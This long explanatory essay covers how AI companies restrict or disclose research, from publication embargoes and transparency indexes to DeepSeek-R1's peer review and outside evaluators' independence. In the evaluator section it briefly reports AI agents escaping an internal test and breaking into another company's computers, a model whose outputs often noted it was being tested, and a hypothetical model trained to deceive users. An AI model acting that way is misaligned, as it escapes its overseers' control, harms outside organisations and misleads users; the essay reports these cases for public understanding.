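An embargo is a fixed period that an employer makes researchers wait before publishing a finished paper. With a six-month embargo, the company keeps its lead for six months, or until rivals find the method if that is sooner. The cost of publishing falls to v × (T − 6), or to zero if T is less than six. But B also falls, because the news is older and the researchers have had to wait.

The following numbers are invented. A lead is worth $2 million a month to a company, publishing today is worth $14 million, and publishing after a six-month embargo is worth $10 million. If a rival finds the method and publishes it before the embargo ends, the company's own paper is worth only $3 million.

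| Months until rivals would find the method | Publish now | Publish after six months | Never publish | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 − 8 = 6 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0 | Publish now |
| 10 | 14 − 20 = −6 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 0 | Publish after six months |
| 24 | 14 − 48 = −34 | 10 − 36 = −26 | 0 | Never publish |

A six-month embargo is a mistake if rivals would find the method in four months. If they would take two years, six months is far too short, and the company does best by not publishing. The embargo pays only in between, where it protects a lead worth $12 million at a cost of $4 million in delayed benefits. The company then publishes late what it would otherwise have kept to itself. An embargo can therefore increase how much a company publishes when the alternative is silence, but it leaves everyone outside the company worse off when the alternative is publishing immediately.

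The example overstates the cost of publishing, because rivals can't use a method the day they read about it. If they need three months to get it working, a company that publishes the ten-month method today gives up seven months of lead, worth $14 million, and breaks even. Rivals would need less time if the company also released its code, which is a reason to publish the paper and keep the code private. When DeepMind did that with AlphaFold 3, the first outside version took about four months.

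In practice nobody knows T, since it depends on what people at other companies are working on. Managers probably delay too long, because they will notice a rival who profits from their paper but not the researchers who didn't apply for a job because the company hadn't published.

### The open laboratories of the 2010s

Companies gave up little by publishing in the 2010s. Few products depended on the latest neural network, so each month of a lead was worth little, and most leads would have been short because many groups were working on similar ideas. The benefits were large because companies needed to recruit experienced researchers, nearly all of whom were at universities. Google started its Google Brain team in 2011 and bought DeepMind in 2014. Yann LeCun, whom Facebook hired in December 2013 to set up its AI laboratory, has said open publication was one of his conditions for taking the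 job. When OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015, its founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. By Coakley and colleagues' count, companies' share of papers at the main conferences was highest between 2018 and 2021.

Google published the Transformer paper in 2017 and used the design in its own search engine and translation service. OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it. Publishing the paper helped a competitor, but withholding it might not have kept the design from others for long. The idea of attention came from a 2014 paper by university researchers in Montreal, so somebody else might have found the rest fairly soon.

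ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave companies a stronger financial reason to hold research back. A lead in language models was suddenly worth a lot of money every month, and the people who could build that lead already worked for companies.

### DeepMind's rules

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists there. DeepMind had introduced a tougher vetting process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to Slashdot's summary, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Two people said that researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", one researcher said. Employees described both refusals and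 delays, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers that contained ideas competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini models look bad. It also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. One employee told the *Financial Times* that managers worried that publishing it would look like starting a feud. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said that it publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem.

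The calculation above explains why a company would embargo a new method, but not why it would hold back a poor test result. A paper in which Gemini loses to a rival contains nothing for the rival to copy, so withholding it only protects the company's reputation. It also misleads readers, which is worse than making them wait. If a company runs ten fair comparisons, wins six and publishes only those six, outsiders see a model that always wins. Readers who suspect this will also discount the honest comparisons.

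The delay mostly hurts the researchers. If a six-month embargo also covers submission, a paper that could have gone to NeurIPS in May has to wait until November. It can then go to ICML in January and appear in July, fourteen months after it was finished instead of seven. The researchers may also lose the credit if a rival publishes first. ICLR makes a four-month allowance for very recent work, but that doesn't cover a rival's paper published at the start of a six-month embargo.

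Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. This statement is compatible with nearly everything the staff described. The staff's accounts are anonymous, and outsiders can't check them by counting papers, because DeepMind may have published fewer for other reasons, such as moving people to Gemini.

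### Meta and OpenAI

Meta kept publishing longer than most, but Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". That October *The Information* reported that Meta had begun requiring an extra review before researchers at its original AI laboratory could publish. The change upset some of them, and LeCun had reportedly talked about stepping down as chief scientist. In November he announced that he was leaving to start a company. He had also disagreed publicly for years with the industry's bet on large language models, so the new rules were at most one of his reasons.

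The disputes at OpenAI have been more about research that might embarrass the company than about methods. In October 2023 Helen Toner, a member of its board, co-wrote an academic paper that compared OpenAI's conduct on safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. The *New York Times* reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained to her about it weeks before the board briefly removed him. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser, left a year later and wrote that so many people now reviewed OpenAI's publications that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He accepted that a company needs some limits and had helped write OpenAI's, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much".

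In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release research on the economic harm AI might do, and that an economist, Tom Cunningham, had left partly for that reason. He told colleagues there was a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that a company that releases AI should help solve the problems as well as write about them. None of this shows that OpenAI suppressed a particular finding, but competition can't be the reason for holding back a study of job losses, because it gives rivals nothing to copy.

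### The 317 companies

In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and Stanford's John Ioannidis posted a preprint on the research record of all 317 private AI companies valued at more than $1 billion that existed between 1998 and 2025. Herald Business reported that 166 of them (52.4 percent) had never led a paper. Of the 919,486 AI papers published in 2025, these companies led 950, about one in a thousand.

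Ioannidis had been asking for this kind of evidence since 2015, when he pointed out that the blood-testing company Theranos, which later turned out to be a fraud, had almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. Researchers made the same complaint in an earlier study of health-care start-ups. They said start-ups needn't spend heavily on papers, but that sharing confidential data with investors or regulators "cannot replace more open scrutiny by the scientific community" (quoted in Healthcare Dive).

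Among the AI companies that did publish, a small group accounted for most of the publications and citations. The team found 2,077 publications, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed and 688 preprints. Sixteen companies produced 59.9 percent of them and received 92 percent of the citations. OpenAI received 39.4 percent of the citations, followed by the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii with 26.6 percent and Hugging Face with 6.9 percent. The other 135 companies that led any publications led about 830 in total, or roughly six each. Grasso (2026), in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche*, adds that Chinese companies published more steadily than American ones.

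Even the leading companies relied on a few people. OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, and eight of them had written five or more of the papers the team counted. Many of its employees work in sales, law or product engineering, so it would be fairer to compare the eight with the number of researchers. Of the 1,988 company authors the team identified, 38 percent also had a post at a university or research institute.

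Among 317 companies, the correlation between valuation and number of papers was 0.017, practically zero. Loisel and colleagues conclude that investors pay almost no attention to a company's publications. The result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.13, but that would also be weak. If this is an ordinary correlation, a few extremely valuable or prolific companies could also hide a pattern among the rest.

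Publishing can benefit companies even if it has zero correlation with their value. If companies that gain from publishing do it and the others don't, the two groups could end up equally valuable. Arora and colleagues found that listed manufacturers with more publications were worth more, but those were mostly older companies with a stock of patents that could put the research to use.

The count also misses a lot. It covers only private companies, so it excludes Google and Meta, which have published far more than most start-ups. It leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many start-ups announce their models. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face calls this the "blogification" of research and thinks the venue matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its claims and build on them. Loisel and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed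 work by people who didn't disclose their employer. A paper counted only if a company researcher was one of its principal authors. 许 gives the rule as first or corresponding author and Grasso as first or last, which could give somewhat different totals for companies that mostly collaborate with universities.

The study is good evidence that most highly valued AI start-ups do not play a leading role in the scientific literature. It can't show how much they disclose in other ways, or that the field's largest companies have stopped publishing.

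### Who left DeepMind

If researchers accept lower pay so they can publish, a company that restricts publishing should expect some of them to leave. In August 2026 Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where technical staff work, published figures on 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies that seem to fit this. DeepMind hired about twelve of these people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for every one who left in the third quarter of 2026, Nolan reported. DeepMind's share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive.

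Competition from ChatGPT could explain both the publication rules and the other changes at Google during the same period. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023 and put far more of its researchers to work on Gemini. Five current and former employees told Nolan that people had left because rivals offered a lot of cash, morale was poor, Google seemed to be behind, and shares in OpenAI or Anthropic might soar when those companies went public. A former engineer complained that people who had joined a research laboratory "suddenly" had to build products for Google.

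The ratio is also hard to interpret because it depends on hiring as well as departures. If a laboratory hires 120 people and loses 10 in one quarter, then hires 20 and loses 10 in another, the ratio falls from twelve to two even though the same number of people left. Companies that are growing fast therefore have high ratios. Anthropic's was 22 in 2025 and OpenAI's was 5.7, but their research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152 and 97 percent a year, compared with 27 percent at DeepMind. Two values three years apart also can't show whether the ratio fell faster after the rules changed.

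Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. None of these was an obvious choice for someone who mainly wanted to publish, but DeepMind's publication rules could still have been a cause. If researchers had accepted lower pay because they could publish, they had less reason to accept it once they couldn't, and more reason to go wherever paid the most.

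The best test would compare researchers whose papers the rules cover with colleagues whose papers are exempt. Zeki's data allow a rough version of this comparison by specialty. Specialists in language models and in systems that combine text with images made up 19.2 percent of DeepMind's leavers but 15.6 percent of its joiners, while it gained ground in robotics and machine learning for science, where an embargo on generative AI should matter less. But rivals were also offering the most money to language-model specialists, which could also explain the difference. The AlphaFold 2 team doesn't fit the pattern, since it worked on proteins and 13 of its paper's 29 named authors have left.

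## What developers of the largest models disclose

Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable models of their time, still publish a long document with almost every new model. Since 2020, these documents have included more about how a model behaves and much less about how its developer built it.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI's researchers posted *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on GPT-3, in May 2020. It describes a Transformer with 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. It lists five sources of training text and the share each supplied, from 60 percent for a filtered copy of the web to 3 percent for Wikipedia. It also reports that training took 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations.

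Readers could check these figures against each other. Training a Transformer takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion is 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla team used the same figures to argue that GPT-3 was too large for its training data. It had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, and the team recommended about 20.

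The GPT-3 team also looked for test questions that might have appeared in the model's training text. They set aside every test example that shared a run of 13 words with that text, and compared the model's score on the rest with its score on the full test. They disclosed that a bug had left some of the overlapping passages in the training text. But they did not release the training code or the weights, and they never identified two collections of books that supplied about a sixth of the text.

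OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is about 100 pages long but describes how the model was built in only a few sentences. OpenAI trained a Transformer-style model on public and licensed data to predict the next token, then adjusted it using human ratings of its answers. The company gave no figures for the model's size, data, hardware or computing, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Neither concern obviously applies to everything OpenAI left out, since details such as the mix of languages in the training data would hardly help a rival or a criminal.

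OpenAI also claimed to have predicted GPT-4's error on a test set using smaller models that took at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. The supporting chart shows computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so readers can see that the prediction worked but can't place another company's model on the chart.

Outsiders could still check some claims about behaviour. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, found that this figure came from a comparison with a February sitting, which attracts many people who have already failed once. Compared with a July sitting, he estimated that GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile. He used public data on human test-takers and needed no access to the model's internals.

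### Five documents compared

The table compares these two documents with three later ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a closed model, which customers can use only through Anthropic and its partners. The Chinese company Z.ai published a report on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in the same month. Olmo 3 (November 2025) is a report from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle that publishes everything needed to build its models.

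| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | GLM-5 (2026) | Olmo 3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Full description | "Transformer-style" | Not given | Full description | Full description |
| Parameters | 175 billion | Not given | Not given | 744 billion, 40 billion active at a time | 7 and 32 billion |
| Data | Sources and shares, two unidentified | "Public" and "licensed" | Broad categories and a cut-off date | 28.5 trillion tokens, make-up outlined | The data itself, about 6 trillion tokens |
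| Computing | Total given | Not given | Not given | No total | Hardware and time |
| Training method | Main settings | Outline | Outline | Stages described | Full recipe |
| Training code | No | No | No | For part of the training | Yes |
| Weights | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, with intermediate versions |
| Evaluations | Benchmarks, checks for overlap with training data | Exams, benchmarks, tests for risks | Benchmarks and long tests for risks | Benchmarks | Benchmarks, with the code to rerun them |

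A system card is a developer's account of the tests it ran on a model and the model's safeguards. Anthropic's is about 200 pages long, and a company deciding whether to give the model access to its e-mail would learn more from it than from the GPT-3 paper. It includes results unflattering to Anthropic. Apollo Research, an outside tester, drew no firm conclusions about the model's intentions because the model's output so often mentioned that it was being tested. The card gives researchers almost no information they could use to work out why the model behaves as it does.

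Researchers can test and adapt GLM-5, but without the data and the rest of the training code they can't find out which of Z.ai's choices made it perform well.

Ai2's releases allow a true reproduction, though few universities could afford one. Ai2 estimated that the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. Without repeating the whole run, researchers can load versions of the model saved during training to see when it picked up a skill. Ai2 also offers OlmoTrace, which finds passages in the training data that match the model's answers word for word.

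Ai2's models are much smaller than the leading closed ones but perform well for their size. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that an updated 32-billion-parameter Olmo matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. However, a small model can match a large one on mathematics problems and still know far fewer facts.

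Fully open releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. In the introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model's weights, data and training code, so the sixteen were presumably the better-known commercial models.

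### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since October 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored the disclosures of developers of foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many uses. When the first scores came out, Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, thought companies were becoming less transparent and gave OpenAI as an example, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

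*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's latest method, which gives a company one point for each of 100 yes-or-no items on which it has made enough information public. Thirty-four items concern the resources behind the model, such as data and computing, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release. Two people scored every item independently and agreed on 89.4 percent of them. Each company then saw its draft score and could reply, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

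The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Wan and colleagues kept only nine items unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and adapted the rest, often making them stricter, so a company that disclosed the same things in both years could have lost points. The four companies added in 2025, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5, and some of the best scorers of 2024 dropped out. For the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by six points, from about 55 to 49.

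The average for the nine combines gains and losses. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, gained 31 and 16 points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, and the other four lost less than ten each. Some of the losses occurred because developers disclosed less. AI21 Labs published the computing, energy use and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model, but not those behind its 2025 model.

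According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to prepare a report in 2025, down from 74 percent. The researchers gathered the information themselves for Anthropic, Mistral and the four newcomers, and they may have missed things that employees would have known to mention. To reduce this risk, they also had an AI agent search, and it found information they had overlooked on an average of 13 items per company.

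A total score counts very different disclosures equally. Releasing the weights and publishing the terms of use each earn one point. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, therefore scored three points below o3, a closed OpenAI model. The table gives the share of items satisfied on some topics.

| Topic | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o3 | Claude 4 | IBM Granite 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company obtained its data | 17% | 8% | 25% | 100% |
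| Size and make-up of the data | 20% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Computing | 44% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 0% | 25% | 100% |
| Risks | 20% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Safeguards in the model | 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 71% | 57% | 100% |
| Total score | 32 | 35 | 46 | 95 |

DeepSeek disclosed more of what researchers need to rebuild a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more of what customers or regulators need to judge its risks. Averaging the two kinds of disclosure together makes the companies look alike.

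IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything, though IBM had less to lose than the developers of larger models. It reported that its 8-billion-parameter model cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Wan and colleagues found that the developers thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it. They also found that none of the 13 companies reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which OpenAI had done for GPT-3 in 2020. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a model scored well because it was capable or because it had memorized the answers.

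The 2025 transparency scores were still the latest in mid-October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported them and warned Brazilian readers that the criteria had changed. Ai2 doesn't appear in the 2025 rankings because Wan and colleagues left out non-profits.

### Code, size and openness in the AI Index

Stanford HAI tracks what developers disclose about each model on a list of notable models kept by the research institute Epoch AI. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code open source for four. In 2020, about as many models had open code as had unreleased code. The most common way to release a model in 2025 was through an API, a paid connection to the company's computers, which developers used for 45 of the 95.

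Epoch's staff choose the models by hand, partly for performance and historical importance, so these counts describe prominent models, not the whole field. The report also gives the share of notable industry models without training code as over 90 percent. This is consistent with the overall figure of 80 of 95 models, or 84 percent, if nearly all 80 were among the 87 models that companies built alone.

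When developers withhold basic facts, researchers can no longer follow the field. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer report theirs, so the apparent plateau may only reflect missing data on the largest models. Epoch can often estimate the computing used to train a model from the company's hardware. When it can't, it may infer it from the model's performance. Such an estimate can't be used to study how much extra computing improves performance, because it was itself derived from performance.

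The report also cites an openness index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Olmo 3 32B Think and K2 Think scored highest and were the only models to earn any points for disclosing pre-training data. Stanford HAI describes the scores as mostly between 2 and 16 out of 100, but its chart ends at 18, so they appear to be raw points out of 18. If so, the two leaders' 16 points are about 89 percent of the maximum, and their lead over the closed models is far wider than the text implies.

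### DeepSeek-R1, from preprint to *Nature*

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence, along with six smaller models and a 22-page preprint. OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, a few months earlier without explaining how it was trained, so other researchers most wanted DeepSeek's description of how it had trained R1.

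The method uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions. For each question, the model writes a group of attempts. The program gives a correct attempt a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to

(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If one of four attempts is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all four are wrong, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The questions must therefore be neither too hard nor too easy for the model at that moment.

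DeepSeek applied the reward method directly to an existing model, V3, to make R1-Zero. The model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from about 16 percent to more than 70, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a small set of readable solutions, then alternated the reward method with further training on the model's best answers.

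*Nature* published a revised version of DeepSeek's paper on 17 September 2025, after eight referees had reviewed it. Large commercial language models had almost never been peer reviewed. In response to the referees, DeepSeek gave more detail about the kinds of data it had used, added safety tests, and described the model in less human terms. *Nature* also published the referees' reports and DeepSeek's replies.

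The *Nature* version also gave a cost of about $294,000 for the reasoning training, which used 512 Nvidia H800 chips. That figure excludes V3, whose final training run DeepSeek had priced at about $5.6 million, and the experiments that preceded both runs. Some news reports mistook it for the cost of the whole model.

OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that it had not copied reasoning examples from those models, but that its V3 model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text generated by other companies' models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he couldn't be certain of this, but he found DeepSeek's account plausible because other groups had got good results from the training method without such examples. The referees hadn't seen the training data, so their review couldn't settle the dispute.

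DeepSeek kept most of the training data to itself and released samples. It also kept the software it trains with, so nobody outside can reproduce R1. Several groups re-implemented parts of it:

- Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter model a number puzzle by the same method within days, for less than $30.
- Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1, which Tunstall worked on, to write the missing code and build open sets of worked solutions.
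- A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried the method on a 32-billion-parameter model in *DAPO* (2025). DeepSeek had reported 47 percent on the AIME for a model of that size. The team's plain version of the published method got 30 percent, and they suspected that the preprint had omitted important details. They reached 50 percent after four changes, one of which was to skip questions whose attempts were all right or all wrong.

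These attempts are good evidence that the central idea works, but weaker evidence about R1's exact results, because most of them used models less than a twentieth of its size.

Some of the successes are also open to doubt. Many groups started from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere rewarded one Qwen model at random rather than for correct answers. Its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 with correct rewards. Random rewards did not help Llama models or Ai2's OLMo. One possible explanation is that Qwen had already been trained on similar problems, and the random rewards only made it more likely to use what it had learned. Outsiders can't check this because Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's training data.

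### Mathematics from unreleased models

A company can also publish a result while keeping the system that produced it private. In mathematics, others may still be able to check the result in full.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X during the football World Cup final in July 2026. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, according to Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*. The conjecture is about sets of formulas built only from multiplication and addition. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such formulas stretch space around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the conjecture says, then different inputs must always give different outputs. Alpöge's formulas are

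a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Their determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs x = 0, y = 0, z = −1/4 and x = 1, y = −3/2, z = 13/2 both give a = −1/4, b = 0, c = 0, so the conjecture is false. Anyone can check the two outputs by hand, and Alpöge linked to an online calculator that confirms them. Mathematicians accepted the result within about a day, without a preprint or a referee.

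On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a small program confirm that each step follows from the ones before, so these results are easier to check than most. Readers don't have to trust OpenAI, the model or a referee about the argument, but they still have to read the statement of the theorem, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians will have to check those by reading them.

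Other mathematicians can build on the theorems, but AI researchers learn very little from them about the model. The successes don't show how many problems the model failed on, how much computing each proof took, or how much help people gave it. A model that solved 722 problems might have tried 1,000 or 100,000. Hammersley also worries that the best mathematics will move to the few people who can use unreleased models, usually employees of the companies that make them.

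### What outside evaluators may publish

A company that won't publish how its model works can let outsiders inspect the model and publish what they find. How much readers can rely on their findings depends on who decides what the outsiders may write.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published on 13 October, cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have employees watch the evaluators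 at work, and another would stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. One source agreed that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. OpenAI said it was asking only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

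The sources are anonymous, and the terms were still changing when Reuters reported them. A contract that Reuters saw is firmer evidence, and it can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but here the confidential information may be what makes a model risky. For example, an evaluator who found that a training technique made a model deceive its users might be unable to name the technique.

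OpenAI has already redacted one important report. In July 2026 a group of its AI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI let two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The groups had planned a two-day visit, but they found gaps in the data and needed six days over three visits. They received the fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

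They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident had shaped their judgement in drafting and redacting. This problem is subtler than censorship, and better contracts would not remove it, because an evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason to be gentle even if the company never asks for a change. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost".

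More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Later that month, executives from six companies signed an accord with President Trump in which they promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but it has no rules for how such reviews should work.

Even fully independent evaluators would be limited in what they can establish. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results mean much outside the test's settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results become less reliable as systems become more complex. Redacting the details of a test does the most harm where the science is weakest, because other researchers need those details to judge how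 far the result extends.

### Telling regulators, and telling everyone

A company can also disclose information to a government without publishing it. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the architecture, number of parameters, training method, and computing power and energy used. They must give it to the EU's AI Office on request, and officials must keep it confidential. The office can therefore obtain nearly everything that OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report.

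Confidential disclosure to officials may be enough for some purposes. An official can check whether a company has told the truth about its safeguards without rivals benefiting. But researchers can't use a confidential file to reproduce a result or improve on it, and the public has to trust that officials have the time and skill to read it well.

The Act does require one public document, a summary of the content used for training. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. It also covers developers of open-source models, whom the Act exempts from some other paperwork.

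The AI Office's template asks developers to name the main public datasets and the web domains they used most, and to say whether they used licensed material, customers' data or text written by other models. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights, and a newspaper could learn from it that a developer had copied its website. A researcher would learn much less. For the amount of text, a developer only has to tick one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion would both fall in that range, as would a dataset a hundredth the size of GPT-3's.

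## How withheld methods spread anyway

A company that leaves a method out of its reports has it to itself only until rivals learn it elsewhere or work it out. Outsiders rarely see when that happens, because companies don't announce that they have copied something. It is easier to measure how long others take to match a finished model, as Ben Cottier did for GPT-3 in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, his 2022 study for the think tank Rethink Priorities.

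### Two years to copy GPT-3

Cottier examined GPT-3 and eight similar models. OpenAI kept little of GPT-3's method secret when it published the paper in May 2020. Within seven months, DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher. Meta was the first to succeed in deliberately copying GPT-3, with OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried and failed.

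Cottier concluded that the cost of computing had slowed the others most. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing including trial runs. Meta needed about $1.7 million for its final run and $6 million in all, partly because its chips were up to six times more efficient.

Engineering skill was the second-biggest obstacle. Cottier thought a team with about $10 million for computing could afford some failed runs and needed about four people with two years' combined experience of training large models. With $2 million, it could afford almost no failed runs, and only three to seven laboratories in the world had the staff and machines to succeed. Missing information barely mattered, because most of the ideas were public and collecting the raw text cost well under $1 million.

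These are one researcher's estimates, and the ranges are wide ($5 million to $33 million for GPT-3's final run). The order of the obstacles is more reliable than the amounts. Cottier estimated that computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries for a typical project, and even his low estimate was three times as much.

He also estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. He thought both delays had probably slowed other developers but did not measure by how much. In late 2022 he gave a 70 percent chance that the leading developers would publish less about their language models. OpenAI's GPT-4 report, a few months later, fitted that forecast.

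### Learning that something works

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier thought they had lacked a reason to, because they didn't realise how useful such a model would be or how predictably it would improve with size. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up the other projects, ahead of donated computing and free software for training large models.

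A company that withholds its methods can still show competitors that a result is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy beat his time 46 days later. Landy's run is weak evidence that such knowledge spurs competitors, since he had been within a few seconds of four minutes for more than a year. GPT-3 is a better case because Google and DeepMind clearly had the means to build a similar model beforehand, but Cottier was still inferring what their managers believed. A company that wants customers can't hide that a result is possible, because it has to show them what its product can do.

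### Hints in talks and reports

A rival who also has an outline of the method can do much more. DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 at a protein-prediction competition in late 2020 but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. In the meantime, David Baker's group at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold from the outline. They knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention, that a single network went from related protein sequences to a finished structure, and that part of the network handled rotations in space. They did not know the network's exact design or how DeepMind had trained it.

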